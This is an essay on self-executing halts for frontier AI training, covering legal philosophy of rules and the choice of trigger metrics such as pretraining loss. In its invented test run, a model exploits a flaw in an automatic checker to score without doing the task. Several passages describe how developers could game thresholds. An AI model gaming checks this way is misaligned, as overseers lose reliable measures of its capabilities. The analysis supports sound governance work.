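# Hidden discretion in running and certifying tests for self-executing AI halts

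## What a self-executing halt is and the steps it depends on

A self-executing halt is a rule under which the training, use or release of an AI system must stop once a stated condition holds, with no further vote or policy decision. The condition is the trigger. It might be a score on a test, or the amount of computation that went into training. An invented example, the sample clause, is short enough to follow all the way from its wording to its effect:

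> Training of any model that scores 60% or more on a 100-task test suite must stop until the certifier lifts the halt.

The certifier is the person or body whose formal statement that a model has met the trigger gives the halt its effect.

Rules like this are aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of it. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good grade. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful and honest assistant among the things a model learns in the second stage. During training, developers save checkpoints,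 which are copies of the model at one moment, and testers can examine any of them. A benchmark, such as the 100-task suite in the sample clause, is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method that lets people compare models.

The alternative to a self-executing halt is one that a regulator, a legislature or a company board orders after looking at the evidence and hearing from those who would lose by a stop. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for something of this type in June 2026. His plan included mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In a system like that, someone considers the test results before deciding whether to order a halt, whereas the drafters of a self-executing halt make that decision when they write the rule, and a test result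 only triggers the halt.

US stock exchanges already run a halt of this kind. According to the investor-education page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trading across the whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% threshold applies. This is about as close to fully automatic as a halt gets, because the index is already calculated for other purposes and the pause ends at a set time. Under the sample clause, somebody has to produce the measurement and somebody has to end the halt.

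### Why anyone wants the rule to be automatic

The plainest reason for making a halt self-executing is speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. By his account, AI models went from barely producing a sensible line of code to writing most of the code the big AI companies ran on in the four years to 2026. If a legislature starts deliberating only when a worrying test result arrives, the developer may have trained the next model before the vote. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that exchanges wrote their stopping rule while everyone was calm, so that nobody has to invent one in a panic.

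A self-executing halt also helps a company keep its commitment to stop. The promise is easy to make, but when it applies, the company has the most to lose by keeping it. An automatic rule binds the company in advance, like the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast while the Sirens sang. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic board member used the same image to describe what the company no longer wished to do.

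A third argument is equal treatment of competitors. AI company employees who called for a slowdown mechanism in 2026 accepted that no lab can realistically ease off alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If the same numerical threshold binds every developer, a careful company need not fear being the only one to stop.

A fixed number should also be harder to lobby against than an official's opinion. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) would ideally have independent assessors estimate how much risk each company creates and let the government enforce a ceiling, for instance less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. But they concede that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the scheme more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than their cruder options.

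All of these arguments assume that the trigger goes off by itself when the facts warrant it. If a person must first determine that it has gone off, then delay, temptation, favouritism and lobbying become possible again. How much room there is for them depends on the drafting and the test.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

The self-executing halt grew directly out of the if-then commitment, a concept that Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, known as the tripwire, then safeguards Y must be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the fallback is for the developer to delay deployment or development.

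In Karnofsky's worked example, the tripwire is an AI's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The notes suggest that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and that the person might be college-educated, with no deep expertise and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but someone had to choose each of those figures. No one can run the direct test, because it would involve making the weapon. Testers instead use laboratory work with a harmless stand-in or, far more often, questions about chemistry and biology. Karnofsky treated the need to ensure that testers run the tests correctly and interpret the results reasonably as a separate problem.

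Several companies wrote policies that follow this pattern. OpenAI's early framework allowed further development only if a model's risk after safeguards was rated "high" or below, so a "critical" rating meant a pause. Google DeepMind's framework gave the company more discretion. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or add further protocols, such as more precise tests.

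In a sequel, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six candidate tripwires, from weapons advice to the automation of AI research, and observed that the companies' own versions "leave a lot of room for interpretation". One of those versions depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance". Such vagueness did little harm while models failed even easy tests, because a model that cannot answer textbook questions is far from the tripwire on almost any reading. Karnofsky expected the vagueness to become a problem once models passed those tests, and suggested using a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. An example is having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon in question.

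*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) proposed that national AI safety institutes decide when capabilities had come too close to loss of control. One reader objected that a plan that leaves its crucial details for others to work out later is not yet a solution.

Anthropic has since run into the difficulty Karnofsky described. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the company frameworks, and reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, stronger models exist. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

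The same revision dropped the company's commitment to pause. The company mainly argued that stopping alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report a further justification that matters more here. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. This is good evidence, though only from one company's account of itself, that a strict consequence can shift pressure onto the finding that triggers it. A statutory halt with an outside certifier would change who feels that pressure, but it would not make the finding easier to reach.

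### The position in late 2026

Measured limits became an active political issue in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the think tank IFP later put the number above 1,300. The signatories warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said the tools for deliberately pacing development do not yet exist and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them, but they did not ask for a halt.

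Proposals followed quickly, and they conflict. Lifland and colleagues offered several options, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei (2026) insisted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training". At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but asked for legal speed limits. The next day, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The proposal closest in form to a self-executing halt came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who suggested in *Perplexity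 and Intelligence* that developers adopt common measured limits. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and predicted that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if no one works out a better one first.

No self-executing capability halt appears to be in force as of early December 2026. Existing thresholds trigger other duties. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), company frameworks tie stronger security and deployment controls to capability levels. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an outright ban on training above a set amount of computation, but as part of an international agreement that governments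 have not yet made.

Some company policies come closer to a self-executing halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a clause under which development halts when a model reaches a "Critical" capability level and the company has not specified the matching safeguards. The reviewers gave the clause half marks, objecting that specifying safeguards does not show that they work and that a model could reach the critical level during development before anyone detected it.

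### From the text of the sample clause to its effect

Suppose the sample clause is law, and a company is partway through reinforcement learning on a model that may be near the clause's threshold. All figures below are invented.

Someone must first identify the covered model. The company has this week's checkpoint, last week's, and a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one, and the phrase "any model" may or may not cover all of them. The testing date matters as much. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining might solve 35 tasks, while its successor a month later solves 60, so whoever sets the date can determine the outcome without changing the test.

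Next, someone must choose which version of the test to run. Since lawmakers adopted the suite, its maintainers have repaired four faulty tasks that no model could have solved. The repaired suite is a better test, but the original is the one lawmakers considered. The choice can change the score by up to four points. Suppose the tester uses the original.

The tester then runs the test. The checkpoint solves 57 tasks with one attempt at each, and 61 with three attempts and a tool for running code. Both figures are correct. The Carnegie Endowment primer warned that a model may seem to lack a capability and then display it under different prompts, with extra training or with more tools, and recommended a serious effort to get the best performance out of it. The tester decides how much effort counts as serious, unless the drafters have specified it.

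Scoring involves judgment that becomes apparent only when someone reads the answers. In two of the 61 successes, the model exploited a flaw in the automatic checker and never did the task, so a scorer could report either 61 or 59 successes, depending on whether they count those two.

Somebody then has to settle doubts about the score. The tester repeats the run under the same conditions, the scorer strikes out the same two tasks, and this time the result is 60. Somebody must decide whether the model's score is 59, 60 or the average, 59.5, and whether to do a third run. A score of 60 could also overstate what the model can do, if solutions to some of the tasks leaked into the training data and the model remembered them.

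The file then goes to the certifier with all four figures, 57, 61, 59 and 60, each of them defensible. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators today can look and warn but cannot stop anything. The certifier can stop training by signing, but the sample clause sets no deadline for doing so, and training lawfully continues until the certifier signs. A certifier who asks for one more run gives the company another fortnight without making any finding.

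Once the certifier signs, the company must stop training, and someone has to decide which training this covers. It could mean only the current run, every run that starts from the same checkpoint, or even safety training that might make the model less dangerous. Sale and use of the model can continue because the drafters wrote only "training".

Last, the certifier must decide when to lift the halt. An exchange reopens after 15 minutes regardless of anyone's view of the market, but the sample clause sets no time limit or criteria. The certifier might wait for better safeguards, a fresh test or a change of government. The words "until the certifier lifts the halt" therefore give a single office the policy decision that the drafters had removed from the start of the process.

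## Why a numerical threshold still has to be interpreted

Better drafting would reduce the doubts about the sample clause. A longer clause could name the version of the suite, fix the number of attempts and give the certifier a deadline. But some doubts would remain however carefully the clause was drafted, for reasons that philosophers of language and law worked out in the middle of the twentieth century. Their work also helps to distinguish the doubts that a number removes from those it doesn't.

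### Vagueness and open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945, in a paper on whether experience can ever conclusively verify a statement. His German term meant the porosity of concepts, and his colleague William Kneale suggested the English one, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies.

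Waismann imagined checking that there is a cat in the next room by seeing it, stroking it and hearing it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody ever needed to decide.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People's use of "heap" and "pink" fluctuates, and a more accurate rule can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of "tall", which we could agree to apply to a man if his height is at least 1.835 metres. "Gold" already had a precise definition in terms of its spectrum, but Waismann still thought it open, because a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and yet emit a new sort of radiation. Drafters can't write a rule that settles such a doubt in advance unless they know where it will come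 from.

Like the 1.835 metres, the 60% in the sample clause replaces a vague term, here "dangerously capable", with a precise threshold. Once everyone agrees on a score, anyone can compare it with the threshold, but someone must first decide what to compare. Even for height, someone has to decide whether shoes count and when to measure, since people are slightly taller in the morning. Under the sample clause, someone has to decide which object is the model, what counts as its score and which activity is the training that must stop.

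Philosophers disagree about which words have open texture. Many would exempt words for natural kinds, such as gold, because they think science will eventually find the true boundary. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they find it intuitively right that words for artefacts, such as cars and tables, have open texture. An AI model is an artefact, and its makers keep redesigning it, so a drafter cannot rely much on the exemption.

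*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann on different grounds, for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. A certifier needs that separation. An inspector can check the logs to find out whether the tester gave the model a tool for running code. But if everybody knows that the tester did, and they disagree about whether a model with a tool is still "the model", the logs can't resolve the disagreement and somebody has to decide.

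### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the idea famous among lawyers with an example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others.

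Deduction cannot settle the borderline cases that Hart called the penumbra. We can deduce that a ban on vehicles covers an object only after someone has decided that the object is a vehicle. Hart therefore held that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". This point also mattered when the US Supreme Court ruled on automatic budget cuts in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986).

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explains why no rule can be detailed enough to make such decisions unnecessary. Rule-makers cannot know every future combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. People who ban vehicles from a park, for example, have decided that quiet is worth excluding cars. They have not weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because they never considered one. Whoever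 rules on the toy car makes the aim of the ban more definite than the rule-makers left it.

Treating a list of the standard case's features as a complete definition gives certainty, but it settles cases before anybody has thought about them. Hart tried this with "vehicle", defining it as something normally used on land, able to carry a person and self-propelled. Under that definition, a rule banning vehicles from the park must exclude the electric toy car and admit the bicycle.

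### What "model" and "training" leave open

The best parallel for the sample clause is Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother", which Shapiro and Roberts quote. The word is not vague, but technology now means that the woman who produces the ovum, the one who carries the foetus and the one who raises the child can be three different people. It is then fruitless to ask which is the real mother. The word "model" now raises a similar problem. In the simplest case, a training run produces one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and testers score and customers use that same set. Engineers now routinely separate what training produces, what testers score and what customers use.

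A checkpoint is a saved file that does not change as training continues. If "model" means that file, the clause would hardly ever stop anything, because the checkpoint that scored 61 is no longer in training and the version in training has no score. "Model" must therefore mean something that persists through a run, and someone has to determine when one model ends and the next begins.

Next, suppose the company fine-tunes the model that scored 61, training it briefly on a narrow set of data such as insurance claims, and the copy scores 52. The halt applies to the copy if the certifier goes by ancestry, but not if the certifier goes by the copy's own score. If the score decides, a company can weaken a model with a little fine-tuning, carry on training the copy and recover the lost abilities later. If ancestry decides, a hospital that has adapted a downloaded model could have to stop work because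 a different version did well on a test.

Engineers can merge two related models by averaging their weights, and the result is sometimes better than either original. If the originals score 56 and the merged model scores 62, averaging has produced a model above the threshold without any further training. The sample clause would forbid further training of the merged model, but it would not have prevented anyone from making it.

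Tools make it unclear what counts as part of a model. In the sample run, extra attempts and a code-running tool raised the score from 57 to 61 with the same weights. If the model is only its weights, 61 is arguably not the model's score. If the model includes its tools, a software update can push it over the threshold without changing the weights, and so can a customer who builds better tools than the developer did.

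"Training" has clearer central cases. Reinforcement learning changes the weights and developers call it training, so a certifier would need a very good reason to leave it out. Generating training data is much harder to classify. Suppose the model works through mathematics problems, and the company keeps the correct solutions and trains a successor on them. The first model's weights never change, so in ordinary speech the company is using that model, which the sample clause permits. Yet if the drafters wanted to stop capabilities from growing, this may be one of the most important activities to stop.

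Legislators have already answered some of these questions for other purposes. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the computation spent on generating synthetic data towards a model's training total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Definitions like these close the gaps their drafters knew about, but someone must still interpret "material". Both laws also count computation to decide which models they cover, so they do not settle which activities a halt would stop. Hart observed that the canons lawyers use to interpret statutes also contain general words that need interpretation.

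Shapiro and Roberts describe three options for speakers when a new case splits a word's meaning. They can decide whether the word covers the case, let it carry several meanings or coin new terms. New terms are the safest choice for a halt, since a clause could then refer separately to the weights, the system built around them and everything descended from a given checkpoint. Letting "model" carry several meanings is the worst choice, because the company and the certifier will each pick the meaning that suits them.

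### Does purpose decide the clear cases too?

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, thought the trouble was not confined to the penumbra. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) asks whether a Second World War truck in perfect working order, which local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, falls in the core or the penumbra of Hart's rule. Fuller argued that an ordinary car seems an easy case only because we consult the rule's purpose without noticing, and every plausible purpose, whether quiet or safety, would keep the car out.

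Fuller's other example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man is waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who freed the first man and fined the second would be unfaithful to the law.

Both men have counterparts under the sample clause. One would be a university group that trains a tiny model on leaked answers to the 100 tasks to study memorisation. The model scores 98% and can do almost nothing else. On any ordinary reading of the clause, it is a model that has scored over 60%, so its training must stop, although the halt would protect nobody. The counterpart of the man with the pillow would be a company whose checkpoint scores 58% and which has already scheduled another month of reinforcement learning.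 The checkpoint has not crossed the threshold, but nobody doubts that the extra training will take it over.

According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller used the truck example to attack the idea that language alone can fix a rule's core, and would have had little quarrel with the penumbra. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, had already given the fullest defence of following the words anyway. His *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation: the decision-maker must apply it even in a case where it fails to serve the reason behind it. Every such rule will catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. People accept these errors because rules allocate power. A decision-maker who may set the rule aside whenever its purpose fails has to judge the purpose every time, and so holds the power that the rule-maker meant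 to keep. Radin (1991), in *Presumptive Positivism and Trivial Cases*, questions parts of Schauer's approach but sympathises with his view that rules allocate power.

Schauer's argument is stronger than Fuller's for a self-executing halt. If a certifier can release the university's model because it is harmless, a certifier can also release a frontier model because its developer offers evidence that it is harmless, and the drafters wanted to avoid hearing that kind of case. It would be safer to write an exemption for very small models into the clause and accept some foolish results for models near the exemption's limit. Fuller is still right about the drafting, because nobody could write a sensible exemption without asking what the halt is for.

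### Final rulings can still be wrong

A certifier who decides whether a threshold has been met can be wrong even if nobody can overrule the decision. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart used a game to show how a final ruling can be mistaken. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. When they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final, their own tallies stop counting, but the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run stands.

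Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer can never be wrong. An ordinary game can survive some bad rulings, but if they become frequent, or if the scorer rejects the scoring rule, the players are no longer playing the same game.

The sample clause contains both games. The certifier who declares the trigger met is a scorer bound by a rule. If the certifier signs for a model that scored 35 on every run, the halt takes effect, but anyone who has read the clause can see that the certifier was wrong. The power to lift the halt is much closer to scorer's discretion, because the clause has no criteria for lifting it. A critic might call a decision to lift the halt reckless but could not show that it misapplied a rule.

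The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a distinction between weak and strong discretion in *The Model of Rules* (1967) that is useful here. An official has weak discretion when applying a standard takes judgement, as when a sergeant is ordered to choose the five most experienced soldiers for a patrol. Dworkin also used the term for cases where nobody can review the official's decision. An official has strong discretion when the authority has set no standard on the point, as when the sergeant may pick any five soldiers. Others can still criticise that choice as stupid or careless, but not as disobedient.

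A tester who must make a "serious effort" to bring out a model's abilities has weak discretion, like the sergeant's, and requiring written reasons will do much to constrain it. A right of appeal keeps an official from having the final say. Neither helps much with the power to lift the halt, which is strong discretion, because a reviewer would have no standard to check the reasons against unless the drafters wrote one.

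Dworkin objected to the idea that judges have strong discretion whenever the rules run out. He argued that legal principles still bind them, such as the principle that no one may profit from their own wrong. Hart's defenders see less disagreement between the two. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* stresses that Hart openly gave courts a creative role and denied only that this turned judging into scorer's discretion. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes a 1956 paper in which Hart treated discretion as a reasoned and constrained way of deciding, between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule. A certifier of AI halts would start with no precedents and few settled principles, so in the first years it would have something close to a free choice on questions such as whether data generation is training, whichever philosopher is right about mature courts.

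### How far the sceptic is right

A complete sceptic would say that every automatic rule disguises somebody's will. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* quotes an old version of this claim, Bishop Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver. On this view, the certifier, rather than the 60% threshold, decides whether a halt happens.

Hart had two good replies. First, the certifier has authority only because a rule creates the office, so the sceptic cannot do without rules. Second, the sceptic asks too much of a rule. A rule can have exceptions that nobody can list in full and still settle most of what people do. For example, breaking a promise to visit a friend because someone else is dangerously ill does not show that promises never bind.

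Easy cases are the practical evidence for this. Nobody goes to court over whether a lorry may drive across the flower beds, so the disputes lawyers study make rules look more uncertain than they are. The sample clause also has easy cases. A model that scores 12 with every tool available is below the threshold, and one that scores 94 at the first attempt without tools is above it. Everyone would notice if a certifier ruled otherwise in either case.

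The invented figures from the sample run allow a rough estimate of how wide the doubtful range is. The choice of suite version moves the score by up to four points, attempts and tools by four, and the disputed successes by two, for a total of about ten. In the same example, a month of reinforcement learning raised the score from 35 to 60. At that pace, a model crosses a ten-point range in about twelve days. Discretion over the measurement would therefore shift the start of the halt by a week or two, but would seldom affect whether it began at all.

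This reassurance has limits. A company with billions at stake has every reason to keep its model's score at 59, or to arrange its work so that the valuable part is not "training". The certifier will therefore see far more borderline cases than a park keeper does, since people don't adjust their prams to sit at the edge of the word "vehicle". Doubts about words are also not confined to a ten-point band of scores. If data generation counts as use, the company can continue it for as long as it likes, whatever the score. So the sceptic is wrong about the number, but much closer to right about "model", "training" and "until the certifier lifts the halt".

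### What to settle in advance

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, offers a way to decide which open questions to settle before a law takes effect. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour has its content beforehand, so a court needs only the facts. If the law instead bans driving at an excessive speed, the court must also decide afterwards what "excessive" means. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply and make it harder for people to know in advance what they may do. The more often the same situation recurs, the stronger the case for a rule, because the rule-maker does the work once and everyone reuses it.

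For the sample clause, this favours settling in advance the questions that every test will raise: which checkpoint to use, how many attempts to allow and which tools to provide. A merger of two companies' models might happen once in several years, and the technique may be very different by then. It makes more sense to name who will decide such a case, and the purpose that should guide the decision, than to guess the answer.

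Overall, though, Kaplow's reasoning counts against automatic halts. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, each case is large and unusual, and the technology changes so fast that a detailed rule may be out of date after a few uses. Under those conditions, a standard applied afterwards tends to cost less than a rule. The reasons to prefer a rule here are mostly the reasons people want an automatic halt, namely to avoid delay, lobbying and the temptation to back out. They may well justify the extra cost, but drafters should expect it to recur, because the definitions will need revising as the technology changes.

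Hart described a middle course that legislatures already use. They set a general standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and leave an expert body to turn it into specific rules, sometimes after a public inquiry, before anyone faces a penalty. A halt law could leave the terms "model" and "training" to be defined in the same way. Published rulings can help in cases the body didn't foresee, because a standard becomes more like a rule each time someone applies it and later decision-makers follow the result. If the certifier rules in March that data generation is training, a rival company knows in June that it must stop generating data too.

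## Choosing what to measure

The sample clause uses a test score as its trigger, but its drafters could have chosen another measure. Most current proposals rely on one of four: how well a model predicts text, how well it performs across many tests, how much computation its developer uses, or how much time has passed since training ended. Each requires different people to make different kinds of judgement, so the choice of measure largely determines who will have discretion later.

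### Pretraining loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in a long text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

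Pachocki argues that training a language model amounts to training a compressor, and that later techniques mostly harness the intelligence this training has already produced. Loss is also practical because it covers many abilities in one number and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Manheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. Somebody would have to certify that milestone, which is a separate problem from measuring the loss.

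The proposal gives a forecast but does not yet set a limit. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

That window is close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's data for the evaluation organisation METR and found that loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 about seven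 weeks later.

Someone would have to choose the limit without knowing which capabilities models would have above or below it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Comparing losses between companies

Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Manheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to guess. For example, "late" is nearly certain after "I really like choco". Cutting text into shorter tokens therefore lowers the average loss per token, even if the model is no better at predicting text.

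In an invented example, two labs test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text, a byte being roughly one English character:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 200 | 208 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.208 |

If the rule forbids a loss below 0.70 per token, lab B must stop and lab A may carry on, although lab A's model is the better predictor. To see why, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, which gives the probability that the model assigned to the whole text. Adding up the losses does the same thing in logarithms. The total therefore shows how well the model predicted the passage, however many pieces the tokenizer cut it into, and lab A has the lower total. To compare texts of different lengths, divide the total by a unit that both labs share:

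loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens ÷ number of bytes

Manheim reports that Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody must also convert the limit, and the result depends on which tokenizer they use. At lab A's rate of 0.25 tokens per byte, a limit of 0.70 per token becomes 0.175 per byte, which neither lab has reached. At lab B's rate of 0.32, it becomes 0.224, which both labs have passed. Whoever picks the reference tokenizer therefore decides whether both companies stop or neither does. Manheim also objected that people who want a common rule in good faith should not leave it to others to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

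The labs would also have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI used a fixed set of data from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Private code works well for tracking one company's progress, because a model is unlikely to have seen it elsewhere. But it is a poor shared test, because rivals could use it only if OpenAI gave it to them, and they could then train on it.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for its best internal model in November 2026, according to 凤凰网. Comparing these numbers directly with OpenAI's window would make it seem that Claude 1 went past it more than three years ago.

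Even OpenAI's own series may not be consistent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord also suggested that a test on code may exaggerate the progress of recent models, because they train more on code.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, checked this on models that anyone can download, measuring loss separately on web text, code and miscellaneous data. Results matched closely across the three collections, but less well across the individual datasets within them. Ord's worry is therefore probably minor for research, but a company just short of a limit could still gain from the choice of dataset. A common limit would need a broad collection of secret text, which someone outside the companies would choose and replace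 when it leaks.

### What a loss limit would miss

In December 2026 Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and then gave three objections to using it as a limit. The most damaging is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. 凤凰网 gives the figures:

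| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the stronger model. Similarly, in Anthropic's data, three successive Claude Sonnet models had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz, who thinks loss is well worth tracking, also reads OpenAI's graph as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

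Ivanov estimated the gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a constant loss, their index scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the overall pace at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because a capped company would put more effort into everything the cap doesn't cover.

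Kaplan's next objection is that companies could game the measure. Companies normally want a low loss, but a company near the limit would want a high one. It could change how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls towards the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. These changes would not necessarily weaken the finished model, and customers do not choose models by their pretraining loss, so a worse figure would do the company almost no harm.

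Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite. Figures that nobody has manipulated can also mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models can have the worse perplexity if its confidence has grown faster than its accuracy.

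Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, also thought it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities a company cares about. Manheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, but agreed that a company willing to sabotage its result on a known dataset could do so trivially. An inspector would have trouble proving sabotage, because engineers also change learning-rate schedules for ordinary reasons and the inspector would end up judging their motives.

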